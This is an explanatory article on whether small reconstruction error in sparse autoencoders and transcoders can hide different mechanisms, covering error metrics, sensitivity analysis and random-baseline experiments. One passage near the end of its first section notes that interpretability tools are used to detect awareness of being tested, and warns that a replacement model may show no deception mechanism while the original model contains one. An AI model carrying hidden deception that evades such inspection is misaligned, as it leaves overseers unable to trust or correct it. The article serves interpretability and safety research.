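# Whether small reconstruction error can conceal large differences in mechanism

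## What does reconstruction error measure, and what does it leave out?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal steps. Researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first, then study the imitation to learn about the original. They judge the imitation largely by its reconstruction error, which is the difference between the values at some point inside the original and the values the imitation supplies for that point. A small error means that the values are close, but the imitation may have computed them differently. Papers tend to blur this distinction because they use the word "faithful" both for matching the original's values and for computing them in the same way.

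### Inside a language model

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one round of the process as two additions:

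x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector for one token at any one point in this process, such as the residual stream at some depth or the output an MLP is about to add.

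The neurons of an MLP are the values between its two matrices, and most of them don't stand for a single thing, such as the past tense or the name of a city. A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that for large models this is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise in networks that have more neurons than they need, and the methods meant to undo superposition can find readable features where there is no superposition. So the fact that a person can make sense of a feature does not show that the feature is part of the network.

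### Rebuilding a vector from a few features

If concepts are overlapping directions, then reading an activation means finding the few directions that make it up. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to do this. It has a dictionary of features, usually several times as many as the activation has numbers. An encoder takes the activation and works out a strength for each feature, which is zero for nearly all of them. A decoder multiplies each feature's fixed direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the classic version, training minimises

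‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt version, each z the strength of one feature (never negative), and λ a weight that the researcher picks. The first term is the squared error: subtract one vector from the other, square each difference, add them up. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to switch features on.

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, (3, 7, 5). The dictionary holds a feature A with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a feature B with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the encoder gives each a strength of 5. A contributes (3, 4, 0), B contributes (0, 3, 4), and the sum is (3, 7, 4). The last number is short by 1, so the squared error is 1. A feature C with direction (0, 0, 1) could supply the missing 1. With A and B held fixed, the best strength z for C minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is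 0.4, the SAE gives C a strength of 0.8 instead of 1 and so understates how much of C is present. Barez and colleagues list this shrinkage among the main reasons for using other designs. The second term of the loss therefore varies between designs, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as a function S that depends on the architecture. In a TopK SAE it is zero, because the network keeps the k largest strengths and discards the rest.

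A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input, and its loss compares its output with the MLP's output. Suppose that an MLP receives (1, 0, 2) and adds (3, 7, 5) to the residual stream. An SAE on that output receives (3, 7, 5) and must reconstruct it. The transcoder receives (1, 0, 2) and must predict (3, 7, 5), so it must do in one sparse step what the MLP does with all its neurons at once.

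Because a transcoder approximates an MLP's computation, it can replace the MLP in the network. A replacement model is a network in which researchers have swapped some of the parts for sparse approximations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one by replacing every MLP in a language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, while leaving attention unchanged. They then graphed how features influence one another on a given prompt. Such a graph primarily describes the replacement model, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, and it holds for the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it.

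### The error measures

Raw squared error is hard to interpret, since activations are large in some models and small in others. The standard remedy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define as

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

with x̄ the mean activation. An approximation that returned the mean every time would score 1, a perfect one 0, and a really bad one can exceed 1. If activations like the one above lie at an average squared distance of 20 from their mean, a typical squared error of 1 gives an FVU of 0.05, or 95% explained variance. Researchers report it together with L0, the average number of features active at once, because anyone can lower the error by letting more features in. "Small" is relative here. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a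 small 18-layer model left a normalised error of about 11.5% with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the figures were 21.7% and 235.

FVU is an average over directions, weighted by each direction's variance. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of the models they studied, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, because language models produce a few enormous values at certain positions. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately can have a very low FVU even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained when the dominant direction was excluded. The overall FVU therefore understated the error in the other directions by a factor of about 890.

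Squared error also doesn't show which numbers are wrong. In the example, the last number was 1 too low, and the error would have been the same if the first number had been 1 too low instead. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves a quantity that the other distorts.

FVU measures the error only at the layer where the researcher computes it, and does not measure how that error affects later layers, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. To measure that effect, researchers put the approximation into the running model and look at its predictions. One common measure is the increase in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a text, so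 a rise means worse prediction. Another measure is KL divergence, which compares the modified model's predictions with the original's, regardless of which token really came next. For original probabilities p and replacement probabilities q, it is the sum over all possible next tokens of p · log(p/q).

Average cross-entropy can stay almost the same even when KL divergence shows that the replacement's predictions differ from the original's. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" and "dog", to which the original always gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the replacement 0.6 and 0.4. Cross-entropy rises by 0.29 where "cat" is correct and falls by 0.69 where "dog" is correct. In a text where "cat" is correct seven times in ten, these changes cancel almost exactly, and a researcher who looked only at cross-entropy would conclude that the swap had changed nothing. Yet the KL divergence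 is 0.09 at every token. Top-1 agreement, which measures how often both models rank the same token first, would be 100%.

One approximation can reconstruct a layer worse than another and still match the model's outputs better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a learned linear correction. This crude replacement matched the model's outputs better than transcoders did, with a lower KL divergence, but reconstructed the layers worse, with a much higher FVU. Extra correction terms lowered the FVU but did not change the KL divergence. They infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison was not quite even, since they trained the correction partly on KL divergence, but it shows that a lower FVU does not guarantee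 a closer match to the model's outputs.

### Activations, outputs, mechanism

A low FVU is evidence that the activations match, and a low KL divergence is evidence that the outputs match. It is a separate claim that the mechanism matches, meaning that the replacement reaches its result by the same intermediate steps as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this property mechanistic faithfulness and explains it using the many algorithms that sort a list.

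Insertion sort and selection sort both turn the list 4, 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but they take different steps. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and slots it into place among those before it, so the list becomes 3, 4, 1, 2, then 1, 3, 4, 2, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Selection sort finds the smallest number still out of place and swaps it forward, which gives 1, 3, 4, 2, then 1, 2, 4, 3, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Their outputs agree on every list of numbers, so an observer could not work out which program was running from any number of finished lists. But if both are stopped after one step, selection sort has the smallest number in its final position, while insertion sort has only put the first two in order. A match of mechanism is therefore a stronger claim than a match of outputs. Programs that take the same steps must give the same outputs, and they also respond alike to interruptions and edits that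 nobody has tried yet.

Even a perfect match in activations and outputs does not show that two networks use the same mechanisms. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed and add to each layer of the replacement model a vector that cancels the reconstruction error there. Every activation and output then equals the original model's. They caution that the mechanisms may still differ, and compare the replacement to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve there but diverges further away. They test mechanistic faithfulness by checking whether the two networks respond in the same way to perturbations.

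Other papers are less careful with the distinction and draw conclusions about mechanism from evidence about outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces an image generator's 32 MLPs with transcoders. The pictures stayed qualitatively the same, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis, that is, for tracing mechanisms. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a small language model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time. On this basis, the paper rules out poor decomposition as the reason a certain kind of circuit failed to appear. Both checks were still worth making, because a poor result would have undermined these conclusions.

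The term "faithful" makes it easy to mistake a match in outputs for a match in computation. Dunefsky and colleagues use "faithfulness" both for the squared error in a transcoder's loss and for the change in the model's cross-entropy. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) first requires that a stand-in's computation match the model's, then defines a faithful stand-in as one whose output differs from the target by less than some small amount throughout a neighbourhood of inputs. This is a demanding test of whether activations match, but a stand-in can pass it while computing its output differently, just as selection sort and insertion sort produce the same sorted list by different steps.

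### From representation to computation

The gap between matching a network's numbers and matching its mechanism was less pressing for SAEs. An SAE models what an activation represents, while the network's own MLP still computes the next activation. Olah argues that if an SAE's features are readable and account for the activations, they are a valid description of what the activations contain, even though the computation may be hard to follow in those terms. A transcoder models the computation itself, so it can have readable features and low error on ordinary text but still use a different mechanism from the network's, which may give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Olah admits that he underrated the size of this change when transcoders came into use in 2024.

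The reason for the change was a good one. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know what switches on some feature after an MLP. An experiment on one input shows that an earlier feature for Polish surnames matters. Would English surnames have the same effect? Does the Polish feature always have it? With SAEs the answer runs through the MLP's many neurons and changes with every input. Between two transcoder features in different layers, the direct influence at a given token is a simple product:

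strength of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The part in brackets is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the input, so it appears to describe how the features connect on any text. Both directions in it come from transcoders, so if a transcoder reproduces the MLP's outputs by a different mechanism, the number describes the transcoder correctly but may be wrong about the model. This input-independent description is what made the method attractive, and it is also the part of the method that relies most on mechanistic faithfulness.

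Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, raise a related objection. Transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they imitate, so it is hard to connect them to the parameters that do the computing, or to use them to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues therefore decompose the parameters themselves. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which only 8 neurons per MLP can be active at a time, so that the true components are known, and checked what an SAE and a transcoder recovered from one layer. Imitating the layer's computation brought the transcoder closer to the true components than the SAE. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the transcoder's features scored 0.709 on average and the SAE's 0.465. But 0.709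 is well short of 1, even though the transcoder's normalised error was only 1%. Olah thinks that requiring a transcoder to match the original model after every layer limits how far its mechanism can drift, though a toy experiment in the same note still produces a mismatch.

This matters in practice for safety research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour in the company's models, including signs of distress and awareness of being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that if a researcher searches a replacement for a mechanism of deception and finds none, the model may still contain one, because the replacement and the model can produce the same outputs by different computations.

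## How can two errors of the same size change the output by different amounts?

Squared error depends only on an error's length, but the error's effect on the output also depends on its direction. Later layers amplify errors in some directions and almost erase them in others. The model's last step, which turns scores into probabilities, then removes some of what is left. For small errors, a short formula accounts for both the later layers and the last step.

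### From an error to a change in the prediction

Suppose the true activation is h and an approximation supplies h + d, so d is the error. The remaining layers turn the activation into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

If d is small, the logits change by roughly Jd. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how far each logit moves when each number in the activation moves a little. The changed logits then shift the probabilities, and *IO-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, derives the resulting KL divergence. KL is zero when there is no error and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero and the first thing to matter is its curvature. For original probabilities p and logit changes Δz,

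KL ≈ ½ × [sum of p·(Δz)² − (sum of p·Δz)²]

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect, and changing the logits of very improbable tokens has almost no effect.

Consider a model with a two-token vocabulary that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. An error that lowers the logit of "cat" by 0.12 reduces its probability to 0.78. The formula gives a KL of 0.00115, and the exact value is 0.00118. If the model had given "cat" a probability of 0.99, the same logit change would have produced about a sixteenth of the KL.

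Combining the two steps gives

KL ≈ ½ dᵀGd, with G = JᵀHJ

where H is the matrix that computes the variance above. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove this for errors at any intermediate layer. It may look as though the formula neglects the curvature of the later layers, since J describes them as if they were linear. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows why nothing is missing at this order: the term that contains their curvature is multiplied by the slope of the KL, which is zero. What the formula does leave out shrinks with the cube of the error's length, while the KL itself shrinks with the square.

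### An invented example

G is symmetric, so one can always choose axes along which its effects separate. Each axis i then has a single sensitivity λᵢ, and the formula becomes

KL ≈ ½ (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … + λₙdₙ²)

An error of length e in a random direction has an average squared component of e²/n along each of the n axes. Its average KL is therefore e² · tr(G)/(2n), where tr(G) is the sum of the axes' sensitivities. If the error instead lies along a single axis with sensitivity λ, its KL is ½λe², which can be far above or below this average.

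In a made-up example, an activation has 100 dimensions, 10 with a sensitivity of 1 and 90 with a sensitivity of 0.01. The KL is half the error's squared length times the average sensitivity, weighted by how much of the squared length lies in each dimension. Two errors of the same length therefore give different KLs only when their squared length is split differently between the two groups.

| Error | Share in the sensitive ten | Average sensitivity | Compared with random |
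|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, on average | 10% | 0.109 | 1 |
| Tilted towards the sensitive ten | 30% | 0.307 | 2.8 |
| Confined to the sensitive ten | 100% | 1 | 9.2 |
| Confined to the other ninety | 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With so many dimensions, few random directions are far from the average. About two-thirds of them have between 6% and 14% of their squared length in the ten sensitive dimensions, so a share of 30% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

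The example also shows that ranking approximations by reconstruction error can go wrong. Suppose one approximation leaves a squared error of 0.05, distributed as in the second row, and another leaves 0.10, all in the insensitive ninety. The first has half the error of the second but about 15 times its KL.

### How uneven real models are

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. They summarised how unevenly sensitivity is spread across directions with an effective rank, which would be 768 if every direction were equally sensitive and 1 if only one direction mattered. The median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. Sensitivity is more uneven at early layers because G at one layer equals G at the next multiplied on both sides by the Jacobian of the layer between, so the distortions from successive layers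 compound.

For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, the effective ranks were between 3 and 6, though the calculation kept only the 50 or so most sensitive directions. The choice of text may have lowered all of these figures. Wang and colleagues used only positions where the three most likely next tokens were forms of the verbs under study and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. When so few tokens are likely, few directions can affect the outcome.

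Their main experiment tests whether G is useful in practice. They added vectors to activations to change the form of the next verb, for instance from "run" to "runs", and measured how much this disturbed the probabilities of unrelated tokens. They chose the vectors either with G or by treating all directions alike. For the same change in the verb, ignoring G caused a median of 1.3 times as much disturbance as using it did in GPT-2 Small. The figures were 1.8 for Llama-3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-8B at early and middle layers, but there was no significant difference in the deepest layers tested.

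An error's effect on the output depends on every layer it passes through, so J has to cover all of them up to the logits. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), which studies the compression of lookup tables inside language models, tested errors of equal squared length in the entries of such a table. Errors along the 16 directions that the next matrix amplifies most changed that matrix's output 1.6 times as much as errors along the 16 it amplifies least, but led to slightly less KL divergence (0.92 times as much). The rest of the network evidently responded less to the larger change.

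The short formula becomes less accurate as errors grow. It keeps H at its starting value, whereas the exact expression for the KL in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) follows H along the whole path from the old logits to the new ones. If "cat" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the short formula gives 0.077 and the exact KL is 0.092. The curve can also have a different shape in real networks. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that as they lengthened an SAE's error, KL typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly in a straight line, whereas a quadratic would keep getting steeper. In models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, an error can also change which sub-networks receive the token, and no smooth approximation can capture that jump.

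Comparing directions seems safer than predicting how much the output will change. In a small synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the longest step for which they could guarantee the KL value. The formula's least disruptive direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true one, where 1 means identical.

### What a bound on accumulated error guarantees

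The formula describes one error at one layer. A replacement model makes a new error at every layer and passes the old ones on. To limit the total, suppose that no layer of the original can stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a factor K, and that each replacement layer adds an error of length at most e. If an error of length E reaches a layer, then the error that leaves it satisfies

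new E ≤ K·E + e

If the error starts at zero, the bound after L layers is e·(Kᴸ − 1)/(K − 1). With e = 0.01 and K = 1.3, the bound grows from 0.01 after the first layer to 0.023 after the second and about 0.74 after the twelfth. The first layer's error accounts for 0.18 of that 0.74, because the eleven later layers can each multiply it by up to 1.3. The bound depends heavily on K. After twelve layers, it would be 0.12 with K = 1 and 2.6 with K = 1.5.

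If the assumptions hold, the final error can't exceed the bound, so a small enough bound guarantees that the outputs match. In practice, the bound is usually too loose to guarantee this. *BALF* (2025) derives a similar bound for compressed networks and calls it informative rather than practical. The bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch an error, so it gets looser as the network gets deeper. The real error may be much smaller. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that errors from different layers can cancel and that later layers can remove an error altogether.

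*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) replaces K with the ratio by which the activation's length grows from one layer to the next, which is easier to measure. The product of these ratios stayed below 530 in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But the paper warns that with this substitution the result is no longer a worst-case guarantee. A layer can leave the length of every activation unchanged and still move two nearby activations farther apart.

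Even a tight bound limits only a layer's outputs, not how they are computed. A lookup table that returned the layer's output to within 0.01 would satisfy the same bound as a faithful copy of the layer.

### True inputs and a replacement's own outputs

The recursion assumes that the error e holds for the inputs the replacement layer actually receives, which already include the errors of earlier layers. Researchers normally train transcoders on the original model's activations and measure their reconstruction error there, so a low error doesn't show how a transcoder behaves on inputs that have drifted from those activations.

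Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways of testing a set of transcoders. In a clean-input test, every transcoder reads the activation that the original model computed. In an error-propagating test, each one reads the activation that the altered network computed. A single-layer test replaces one MLP at a time. If the transcoders copied each MLP's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results, so a large gap between them suggests that the transcoders compute something different from the MLPs. A small gap is weaker evidence that the computations match, since all three tests compare outputs.

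In the twelve-layer example, the errors can only add up, to at most 0.12, if every part of the network receives true activations. If each layer instead receives the output of the layer before it, the bound is 0.74.

Measurements on language models also depend on the test. A replacement model for a single prompt can match the original exactly if researchers add a correction at each layer. Barez and colleagues report that with cross-layer transcoders and no such corrections, the most likely next token agreed with the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the match at each layer "reconstruction" and the match of the whole model "replacement". They care about replacement because a replacement model ought to account for behaviour without help from the original. Their transcoders had a lower FVU than a cruder replacement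 but a higher KL. The transcoders' errors may point in more sensitive directions, or they may grow more as they pass through later layers.

### A whole-model replacement in an image generator

*DifFRACT* reports both kinds of measurement for the same transcoders. The model is FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four passes through the same network. The transcoders replace 32 of its MLPs, one for the image and one for the prompt text in each of 16 blocks. At the end of training, the normalised error ranged from 0.04 to 0.30 for the image transcoders and from 0.001 to 0.011 for the text transcoders. The text errors may be misleadingly low, because the model pads every prompt to 512 tokens and most of the text positions in the training data are padding.

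The paper then replaces all 32 MLPs at once, without corrections, and generates pictures for 512 prompts. It compares the final latents, the compressed pictures that the model decodes into pixels, with the originals. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.784, and the mean squared difference was 0.479. If the two latents are about equally long, a cosine of 0.784 means that the squared difference between them is about 43% of the squared length of either. This is a large change, though it isn't directly comparable with the errors at each layer, which are relative to variance. The pictures kept their composition and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

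In a second experiment, the paper adds a stored correction to each layer, so that only rounding errors remain, and applies the replacement in one of the four passes at a time. The mean squared difference in the final latent was 0.00008 when the replacement was in the last pass and 0.025, about 300 times as large, when it was in the first, because three more passes of the original network then amplified the discrepancy. Even then, the stored corrections kept the match close, with a cosine similarity of 0.985.

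## Do sparse autoencoder errors disturb the output more than random errors?

An SAE's error is whatever its features fail to reproduce, so it is unlikely to point in a random direction. A researcher can test whether it tends to point in directions the model is sensitive to. They replace an activation in the running model with the SAE's reconstruction, then with a random vector equally far from the original activation, and compare how much the predictions change. The experiment is easy to run, but the result is hard to interpret because there is more than one reasonable way to choose a random direction.

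### The original experiment

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size in GPT-2 Small. The tests used 2 million tokens of text, in 16,000 sequences of 128, and most used publicly released SAEs for the residual stream. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, Gurnee made a substitute by adding to x a vector of length ε = ‖x − x̂‖ in a uniformly random direction, so the substitute had the same squared error as the reconstruction. Gurnee then replaced x with either the reconstruction or the substitute, one layer at a time and at every token, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions.

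The SAE reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random substitute did at every layer. Its KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and it raised the cross-entropy 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, so the random error sometimes had the larger effect. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap for attention SAEs because they replace what one layer adds, whereas a residual-stream SAE replaces the sum of everything the model has computed so far.

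The harm comes from the reconstruction's direction, not from shrinkage, which leaves the reconstruction too short. When Gurnee shortened the true activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction, the KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the true length raised the KL slightly.

Another possibility was that an SAE makes similar errors at neighbouring tokens, which add up when attention combines them, while independent random errors would tend to cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at token 32 only and followed the effect over the next tokens, averaged over 16,000 contexts. All the KLs fell, but the reconstruction's was still more than twice the random substitute's at token 32, and also at token 33 except in layer 11. Errors at other tokens can't explain this remaining gap, because only the activation at token 32 was replaced.

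The difference in KL between SAE reconstructions and random errors varies widely across tokens. For single tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random error vectors at layer 6, each as long as the SAE's error, and compared their KLs with the reconstruction's. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random vector, but many others were far worse. Over the full dataset, the whole distribution of KL differences was shifted upwards, so a few extreme cases don't account for the average. Rare tokens were no more prone to large gaps than common ones. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap for the same token at another layer, which suggests that some tokens in context are persistently hard for SAEs to represent.

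Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs better at preserving the model's predictions.

### A defect, an unfair comparison, or good news

The first possible explanation Gurnee lists is that the random errors were a bad baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500, all equally, and KL grows with the square of the error. A random error then has about half its squared length in dimensions that don't matter. An SAE error of the same size confined to the 500 that do matter would produce about twice the KL, without any fault in the SAE. By the same reasoning, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would arise if only 22 to 45% of the dimensions mattered. This is plausible for GPT-2 Small, where the effective ranks reported by Wang and colleagues imply that sensitivity is even more concentrated, though only on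 a narrow choice of text.

Gurnee also suggested explanations that would count against the SAEs. Some information is present at every token, such as the token's position in the text. GPT-2 Small's position vectors occupy about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need some 20 active features to reproduce the position exactly. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE may drop part of the information instead. A random error distorts all the information slightly, which may disturb the model's output less than losing some of it completely.

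A reader who replied to Gurnee's post argued that the result might count in favor of SAEs. If a model stores many features in overlapping directions, each active feature produces faint false readings of the others, and the model has to suppress these. A random error is nearly perpendicular to every feature direction, so it adds a little to thousands of readings, and the model suppresses most of that in the same way. An error in the strengths of a few real features is concentrated on those features, so it is more likely to affect the output. On this view, SAE errors disturb the output more than random errors because SAEs have found the directions the model uses.

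Gurnee replied that the theory seemed to predict that every reconstruction would have a KL far above the random ones, which the 500-sample test had not found. The reader had already pointed out another weakness, that the argument works best if the SAE has learned the right directions and only gets their strengths wrong. A later experiment by Engels and colleagues suggests that wrong strengths account for little of the error. They kept the dictionaries of several SAEs for Gemma 2 9B fixed and used a better search procedure to choose which features to switch on and how strongly. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5%. Most of the error therefore seems to come from what the dictionary can't express with so few features.

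### Random directions that resemble real variation

Lee and Heimersheim tested the first explanation, that the baseline was unfair. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and uniformly random vectors don't reflect this. One remedy is to draw random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance (how much the activations vary in each direction) as real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel had already done this in an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), but they then moved the original activation towards the random one. Lee and Heimersheim noticed that this makes the comparison unfair in a different way.

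Suppose A and B are perpendicular feature directions of length 1, the original activation is 4A, and the random activation is 4B. The baseline moves the original activation toward the random one, in the direction B − A, so every step adds some B and removes some A. Half of the step's squared length comes from removing A, which the model had computed. An SAE's error needn't remove any of A, so the baseline does extra damage unrelated to how realistic its direction is.

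Lee and Heimersheim's "mixture" baseline leaves the original activation out of the direction:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of real activations at the chosen layer.
2. Draw two vectors from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
3. Subtract one from the other and scale the result to length 1.
4. Multiply it by the length of the SAE's error and add it to the original activation.
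5. Run the rest of the model and measure the KL.

In the example, if the two draws were 4B and 4C, the perturbation would point along B − C and leave A unchanged. A second version draws the two vectors from a pool of real activations instead. If activations are sums of features plus a constant, subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant and leaves a combination of real features. Some of those features will have negative strengths, which the model never produces, so even this baseline isn't entirely natural.

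At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, directions that subtracted the original activation raised the KL much more than mixtures did, whether the random vectors were real activations or drawn from the normal distribution. Lee and Heimersheim connect this with an earlier finding by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, that removing a feature affects the output far more than doubling it. The two kinds of mixture had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim and Mendel had previously found the model more sensitive to movement towards real activations than towards artificial ones. That difference now looked like a side effect of the subtraction, and Heimersheim added a note to the interim report to say so.

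Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison. With uniformly random errors, the gap appeared again. With mixtures of either kind, the average KL was generally much closer to that of the SAE's reconstruction. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect disappears with the new baseline, a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

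Gurnee's measurement still holds after this reply, but the word "pathological" is harder to defend. Two errors with the same FVU can differ in KL by a factor of up to 4.5, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses FVU to measure effect. The mixtures are a fairer comparison for judging whether SAE training produces unusually harmful errors, but an undemanding one. A mixture is built without any knowledge of the activation it will disturb, while one might hope that a good SAE would put its errors where they matter least. SAEs trained to preserve the model's outputs do much better than ordinary ones, with a lower KL despite larger errors.

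The same experiments partly support the reader's "good news" theory. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of SAE features that were not active in the text. This always changed the output more than pushing along uniformly random directions. Compared with mixtures, some SAEs' features had more effect and others less, and features from SAEs with a lower L0 had the most. So the model is sensitive to the feature directions, but much of their extra effect over random ones may arise because activations vary along them.

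Matching the covariance has a drawback in models with enormous activation values. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 97% of the variance at a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, so a random vector matched to that covariance would usually lie almost entirely along this direction. Yet across the models they tested, less than 0.3% of the SAEs' squared error lay along the dominant direction. The baseline would therefore mostly measure the model's sensitivity in a direction where SAEs make almost no error. This problem probably doesn't explain why the gap closed in GPT-2 Small, because differences between real activations had nearly the same effect, and most pairs of real tokens contain no enormous value. It could matter a lot in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B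 the share is still 99.7%. Anyone who repeats the experiment on a model like Qwen should remove that direction first.

### Flat regions around real activations

The reader's theory assumes that models suppress small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel had looked for signs of this by taking activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and rotating them towards random ones while keeping their length constant. When they started from a real activation, the KL barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with realistic mean and covariance, the KL rose immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. Heimersheim added that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations.

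On a plateau, the quadratic formula for KL can badly underestimate the effect of an error. It uses the curvature at the true activation, where the output hardly changes, so it predicts that a somewhat larger error will also have little effect, even if that error reaches the edge, where KL rises steeply. The edge is nearer in some directions than in others, so one error may stay on the plateau while another of the same length leaves it. This could partly explain why Gurnee's results varied so much from token to token.

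The ratio between the effects of SAE errors and random errors may also depend on how long the errors are. Another reader of Gurnee's post tried a similar comparison on the first two layers of GPT-2 Small and of Pythia-70M, a smaller model, matching the angle of the error but not its length. At the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small, the random errors had a very large effect, unlike in Gurnee's test. The reader thought both results were correct and attributed the difference to the longer errors in the second test. Perhaps SAE errors disturb the output more than random errors when the errors are short and less when they are long. Plateaus could produce this pattern, since long random errors would leave the plateau too.

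Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. They took pairs of texts that differed only in the last token and gradually turned one text's early activation into the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first text's output, then jumped to the second's somewhere in the middle. For other pairs, it changed at a fairly steady rate throughout. The jump was sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. The plateaus vanished when the researchers held the MLPs' outputs constant, but doing the same to attention had little effect. The MLPs' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and large at the boundary between them.

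*Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that these plateaus, which it calls stable regions, appear to be much larger than the pieces on which an MLP is exactly linear. It also reports that the regions, unlike the pieces, correspond to differences in meaning.

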